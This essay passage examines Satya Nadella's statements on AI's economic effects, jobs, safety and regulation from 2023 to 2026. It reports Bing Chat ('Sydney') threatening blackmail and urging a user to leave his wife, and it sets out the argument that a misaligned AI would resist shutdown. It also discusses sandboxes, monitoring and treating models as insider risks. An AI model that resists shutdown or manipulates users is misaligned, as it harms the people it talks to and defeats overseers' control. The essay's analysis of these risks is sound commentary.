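This is a decent argument against a single winner, but Acemoglu and Johnson complained about two dominant firms, one of which was Microsoft. Nadella told Patel that he likes "a big market that can accommodate a couple of winners", provided Microsoft is one of them. On his account, power also shifts more than it spreads, since even an open model has to run on somebody's computers, and he named the big cloud companies as the most certain winners from AI.

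In the same interview Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10%." At that rate the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 at its usual 3% or so. Patel calculated that this growth would add an extra $10 trillion of output each year.

One advantage of the test is that no AI company can pass it by making an announcement. But Nadella's numbers were loose. He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries. He said rich countries' 2% growth was zero once adjusted for inflation, but the usual 2% figure is already adjusted. Britain's economy probably never sustained growth of even 5% a year during the Industrial Revolution, which he gave as his model.

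Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that growth alone is the wrong thing to measure. In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose for decades while wages barely moved. Nadella said that "the big winners here are not going to be tech companies" but the industries that use AI. His prediction doesn't cover how companies in those industries would divide the gains between owners and employees.

### Nadella's warnings in 2026

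By June 2026 Nadella was worried about the outcome he had thought unlikely. In an essay that month he argued that "a frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". Redmond Channel Partner (2026) explains that his argument distinguishes "human capital", meaning people's knowledge, judgement and relationships, from "token capital", his term for expertise that AI has absorbed and can reuse. If a few models absorb what every company knows, their owners could take most of the value.

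Nadella made this point more bluntly to *The Wall Street Journal*. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* quotes him as saying that if a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He compared the likely reaction to the anger of communities that lost out from globalisation. He also said AI companies couldn't announce the end of white-collar jobs and still expect to use all the power for their data centres.

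In November he went further, telling journalists after a conference speech that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI matters, "at an economy level". He said a successful model could become a healthcare company or a financial firm, or even take over the government. If only one firm were left, "then it's over, right? For all of us." He added that no one could win an election in an economy with only capital and no labour, according to a passage from *The Verge* reproduced in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

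This closely resembles what Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in 2023, except that they counted Microsoft among the villains. Nadella was responding to a question about Anthropic's move into office software, one of Microsoft's most profitable businesses. Microsoft reportedly planned to spend $190 billion on data centres and capacity in 2026, and it sells the cloud services, office programs and development tools that make up much of the "ecosystem" he recommends. He had made the commercial version of the argument in 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"* describes his prediction that platforms, rather than the makers of the best models, would capture AI's value. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, calls the line about ecosystems an excellent one for Microsoft's chief executive but thinks Nadella is probably right.

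Companies have good reason to fear handing their expertise to a supplier that may start competing with them. But Nadella's remedy protects companies, particularly Microsoft's customers, and a firm that controls its own AI can still use it to replace its workers. Acemoglu and Johnson also want workers to have a say in how their employers use the technology.

In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay of 6 December, Nadella (2026) discusses how companies should use AI. He borrows from the economist George Stigler, who in 1961 studied how long a buyer should look for a better price. Each extra search takes time and saves less than the last, so the buyer should stop when the expected saving from one more search no longer exceeds its cost. Nadella applies the same rule to AI, though he doesn't write it as an equation. If V(x) is the value of a task done with an amount of intelligence x,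 and C(x) is the cost, a company gains most by choosing the x at which V′(x) = C′(x), where a little more intelligence adds as much value as cost.

In practice, that means sending difficult cases to the best models and routine ones to cheaper systems. Nadella had said on the *Hard Fork* podcast in June, "Don't use frontier models for non-frontier problems", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft CEO Compares the AI Boom to Outsourcing*. His main example in the essay is Unilever, the consumer-goods company, which worked with Microsoft to process trade claims. Unilever began with a frontier model, then tuned open models until they did about as well on its own tests "at a fraction of the cost".

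The economics are sound and also favour Microsoft, which sells software that chooses between models. Nadella gives no cost figures for Unilever. He also doesn't mention what happened to the people who had handled the claims, which would be the main question for Acemoglu.

### Productivity and jobs so far

Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity only modestly. His 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of economic activity that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving there, about 14.4%, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. These inputs now look low. They came from studies of early language models and leave out new products and faster scientific research. But even a gain ten times as large would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

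Individual studies have found larger gains in particular jobs. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The assistant is the kind of AI that Acemoglu and Johnson favour, since it passed skills on to weaker workers.

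The effect on whole firms is harder to find. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Economists disagree about AI's effect on national productivity. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and thought AI had contributed. The same month MIT promoted a podcast in which Acemoglu said that AI was not improving productivity. One good year can't settle the disagreement, because productivity also jumps when companies grow without hiring for reasons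 unrelated to AI.

The clearest sign of lost jobs is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. They used payroll records of millions of Americans from the company ADP, and controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as higher interest rates. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in the same way, and the losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate work instead of to assist with it. This fits Acemoglu's theory well. In August 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that Brynjolfsson was "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI", and welcomed his calls for AI that complements people.

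By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found little effect in Denmark. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. The data end in 2024 and combine all ages, so they may not show a fall in entry-level hiring. They also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

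## Safety, regulation and the worst case

By June 2023 leading AI researchers and executives were openly discussing whether the technology could kill everyone, which is probably why Dubner asked Nadella about it. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. NBC Philadelphia's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Talks Concerns Around A.I. and Its Impact on Jobs* reported that more than 27,000 people had signed by May, including Elon Musk. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman signed it, as did two senior people at Microsoft, Kevin Scott and the chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, but Nadella did not.

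Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the March letter asked for too little and wanted the labs to shut down their research entirely. In *Microsoft's CEO Responds to Concerns About AI*, Semuels (2023) quotes his prediction that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". The reasoning starts from the fact that developers train a model to behave in certain ways but can't write its goals directly or reliably check what they are. A system can usually pursue any goal better if it has more resources and isn't switched off. If a system with the wrong goal were also much more capable than people, they couldn't correct it afterwards. Critics doubt that training produces single-minded goals, or that AI would improve too suddenly for people to react.

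Freakonomics advertised the episode as covering "the perils and blessings of A.I." But neither Podcast Reports nor Pastis printed the exchanges on safety, regulation and the "doomsday scenario", so the published extracts don't show how Nadella answered or whether Dubner pressed him. Nadella discussed the same subjects in other interviews between February and May 2023.

### Runaway AI and the copilot

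"Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem," Nadella told CBS in February, as Fortune (2023) reported. He said the way to deal with it was to make sure it never runs away, which only restates the goal. His more concrete proposal was to discuss where people use AI before discussing alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. He said the first uses should be ones in which humans are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge. When CBS asked whether AI was leading to a better or bleaker future, he answered "utopia". A few weeks earlier, Altman had said the worst case was "lights-out for all of us".

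Microsoft calls this arrangement "copilot". Nadella told TIME in May that AI was moving "from being autopilot to being a copilot". By autopilot he probably meant systems that act without anyone asking, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed. A copilot writes a draft for a person to read, edit and approve. He told CNBC that AI was "moving fast in the right direction" and that Microsoft had made a design choice to keep humans in the loop.

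The copilot principle's big advantage as a safety measure is that nobody needs to understand or trust the model, because a bad draft does nothing until somebody accepts it. But the person has to notice that the draft is bad, and people check less carefully when the software is usually right. A company can also abandon the design once customers want software that finishes the job alone. The principle doesn't really address Yudkowsky's argument either, because he thought the danger lay in building a system more capable than its supervisors, however its owner planned to use it.

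### The case against stopping

*TIME* asked Nadella about the calls to slow down. He said two discussions were worth having, one about the present effects of AI and one about keeping any intelligent system "in control and aligned with human values". He said governments and regulators would ultimately have to decide. Semuels writes that Nadella "isn't worried", which seems a bit strong given this answer and the one to CBS.

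The interviewer then asked whether it mattered that developers didn't fully understand their own models. Nadella replied that AI was a "stochastic complex system", one partly governed by chance, and that people already dealt with such systems in biology and the environment by testing them, observing the results and deploying what was safe. The interviewer objected that biology already exists, whereas people are creating AI, and asked whether that called for more caution. In reply, Nadella cited Vannevar Bush, the American engineer whose 1945 essay "As We May Think" imagined machines that would extend human memory, and said that declaring "now is the time to stop" didn't seem the right approach. He also argued that the world needed new technology to revive economic growth.

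This answered Yudkowsky better than the March letter. The letter's signatories wanted a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and they said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Microsoft could have spent the six months selling Copilot, which already ran on GPT-4, and achieved much of the growth Nadella was hoping for. His comparison with biology also helps the other side. Doctors do prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, but only after regulators have seen trial results, and no regulator required anything similar for chatbots. He could have argued instead that no one could check whether every lab was observing a pause, which was a serious problem with the proposal.

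### Bing Chat's first weeks

Nadella had also said in February that a new technology can only be perfected "in the market with real human feedback, particularly with A.I." Microsoft was testing that idea the same week with Bing Chat, which it had just opened to a limited group of users.

Some users soon got alarming replies. Semuels recalls that the chatbot threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail. Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist who later interviewed Nadella on *Hard Fork*, talked to it for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

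Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. That fits how language models work, because a dark chat makes further dark text more likely. On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to five questions, then gradually raised the limit over the following months. Scott told Roose that such conversations were part of the learning process and would have been impossible to discover in the lab.

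Scott's defence is only partly convincing. The public launch exposed the problem quickly, nobody seems to have come to serious harm, and the fix was simple. But Microsoft had earlier warnings. In November 2022 a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was rude and threatening. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing its model into Bing without more training. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

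The episode also exposed a gap in the copilot principle. A user can delete a bad email draft before sending it, but a chatbot's reply reaches the user without anyone approving it first.

### The ethics team

In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton first reported this in the newsletter *Platformer*. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, and Microsoft had already reduced it to about seven in October 2022. After the October cut, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, told the team that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed".

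Microsoft replied that it remained committed to developing AI safely. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on this in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. In May it put the total at nearly 350, just over a third of them full-time. So Microsoft's work on AI ethics continued, and the seven people had been a small part of it.

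The choice of team is harder to reconcile with what Nadella was saying. Former members told *Platformer* that product designers often didn't know how to apply the office's principles, and that the team's job had been to show them. Two months after the cut, Nadella told *TIME* that Microsoft was investing in "the engineering process, even the design choices" and not just in abstract principles. Microsoft may have moved that work into the product teams, as its statement implies. But people who report to a product's managers are less able to delay its launch.

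### Who should write the rules

Nadella had wanted some regulation for years. "Just like food safety, there should be AI safety," he said in a talk reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), adding that Microsoft had helped define Washington state's rules on facial recognition. In 2023 he told *TIME* that companies should take responsibility before regulation arrives, but should still expect it. His example was software that imitates human voices, which Microsoft restricted although no law required it.

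Nadella's colleagues disagreed about when governments should step in. In May 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed that the United States license the most capable models through a new agency. He also wanted emergency brakes on AI that controls infrastructure such as the electricity grid. The same month Michael Schwarz, the company's chief economist, said regulators should wait for "at least a little bit of harm" so they could see the real problem. He pointed out that governments began to require driving licences only after dozens of people had died in car accidents, and thought requiring them for the first two cars would have been a big mistake. The Sociable contrasts Schwarz's view with Nadella's remark at Davos in 2024 that the world would no longer put up with technology whose makers hadn't thought through safety.

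Nadella and Schwarz don't quite contradict each other, since a company can think about safety before any law requires it. Schwarz's argument is reasonable for harms that start small and recur, like car crashes or biased hiring software, but it fails for the worst case, where the first accident could be too large to learn from.

Microsoft welcomed regulation in public, but Semuels reported that it and Google had lobbied to keep general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, out of the European Union's AI Act. Nadella said he wasn't familiar with what Microsoft "may or may not be doing" in Europe. He may not have known the details, but the proposal concerned technology central to Microsoft's strategy, and he neither defended nor disowned the lobbying. The lobbying didn't succeed. The final Act covers general-purpose models, with duties that began to apply in August 2025, and Microsoft signed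 the accompanying voluntary code of practice.

*TIME* also asked whether he would accept any limits on military uses of AI. He answered that Microsoft wanted its best technology available to "the very institutions that protect our freedom". Microsoft has since set at least one limit. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

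Nadella's language became stronger in the months after he spoke to Dubner. In October 2023 he compared the arrival of AI to that of atomic energy and called for global regulation, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella compares the advent of AI to the birth of atomic energy*. OnMSFT quotes him saying that people already use powerful technology with "lots of rules, lots of regulations, and a lot of safety standards". In an NPR interview that December, he still said that the makers of AI should take initial responsibility for safety standards, with legislators and regulators then having their say (Michigan Public, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, 2023). Nuclear power companies, by contrast, need a licence before they build a reactor.

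### Liability and sandboxes, February 2025

Nadella discussed safety in more detail with Patel in February 2025. Patel reminded him that he had written in his 2017 book that people might be "birthing a new species", with no upper limit to its intelligence, and asked whether he expected superhuman AI while he was chief executive. Nadella didn't give a date, but said the law would be the main limit on powerful AI, because it assumes that humans own property, have rights and bear liability. He said even the most powerful AI would need authority delegated by a human, and nobody could deploy it unless a human took responsibility for the damage. He said a takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "may be a real problem", but he expected the courts to become a problem sooner, because no society would excuse a person for saying "AI did that".

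Patel objected that some country might have more permissive laws. Nadella replied that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states and criminals. His reply seems too confident. Liability can make companies careful about products they sell, but it makes someone pay only after the harm. A takeoff could begin inside a lab, before there is a product or a customer, and nobody could compensate the victims of a global disaster.

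Patel then brought up the chatbot Sydney, which he called a charming example of misalignment because it could do so little. He asked what Microsoft would do about AI agents, which might work for weeks and coordinate with one another. Nadella said Microsoft set aside computing power for alignment, though he gave no amount, and would monitor AI systems while they run, as it monitors other software for cyberattacks. He wanted a guarantee that agents doing long tasks would stay in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can't affect other systems. Patel pointed out that models with web search were already outside the sandbox. Nadella responded with a narrower control, which was to limit where code written by a model can run.

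The same month, Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, a policy for its most capable models. The company tests whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could do advanced work autonomously. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a serious risk enough. So by 2025 Microsoft accepted that pausing could sometimes be right, as long as it made that decision itself.

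### Models as insiders

A Microsoft draft from September 2026, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, sets out how the company's own models should behave. THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. These rules directly address the worst-case argument, in which a system resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal.

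But writing the rule down is much easier than training a model to follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The company plans to guide development with a revised version from 2027. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, while many Microsoft products run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nadella argued in October that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised ("Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks", The Next Web, October 2026). He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. This is a sensible rule for agents because it doesn't assume that alignment has worked. Unlike the copilot of 2023, whose user approves each piece of work before it has any effect, an insider acts alone, so somebody has to notice when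 it goes wrong. The power to stop a model is of little use if nobody is watching, or if the model finishes before anyone can react.

His views on the science have changed more. In his essay of 6 December, Nadella calls the debate about how to pace the most capable models "the right debate to have" and attributes it to "our current lack of technical and scientific understanding" of how to keep them aligned and safe as they grow. He says this matters more as models enter fields such as cybersecurity, cryptography and biology, where the same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. In 2023, when *TIME* raised the same lack of understanding, he treated it as a normal feature of complex systems.

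He still doesn't advocate a pause or say how fast the labs should go. He welcomes what he calls the White House Super Intelligence Accord and the industry's coordination with the federal government, but the rest of the essay is about how companies can use AI more cheaply. He returns to safety to support his advice to give routine work to cheaper models. Using an extraordinarily capable model for that work, he writes, may expose a company to more insider risk if the model isn't aligned.

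Some of the systems he recommends in the essay have no role for a user like a copilot's. He describes "decision engines", which choose among a fixed set of options in milliseconds and can also decide when to call on a larger model. No person can approve choices at that speed, so the people in charge can only set the options beforehand and check the results later.
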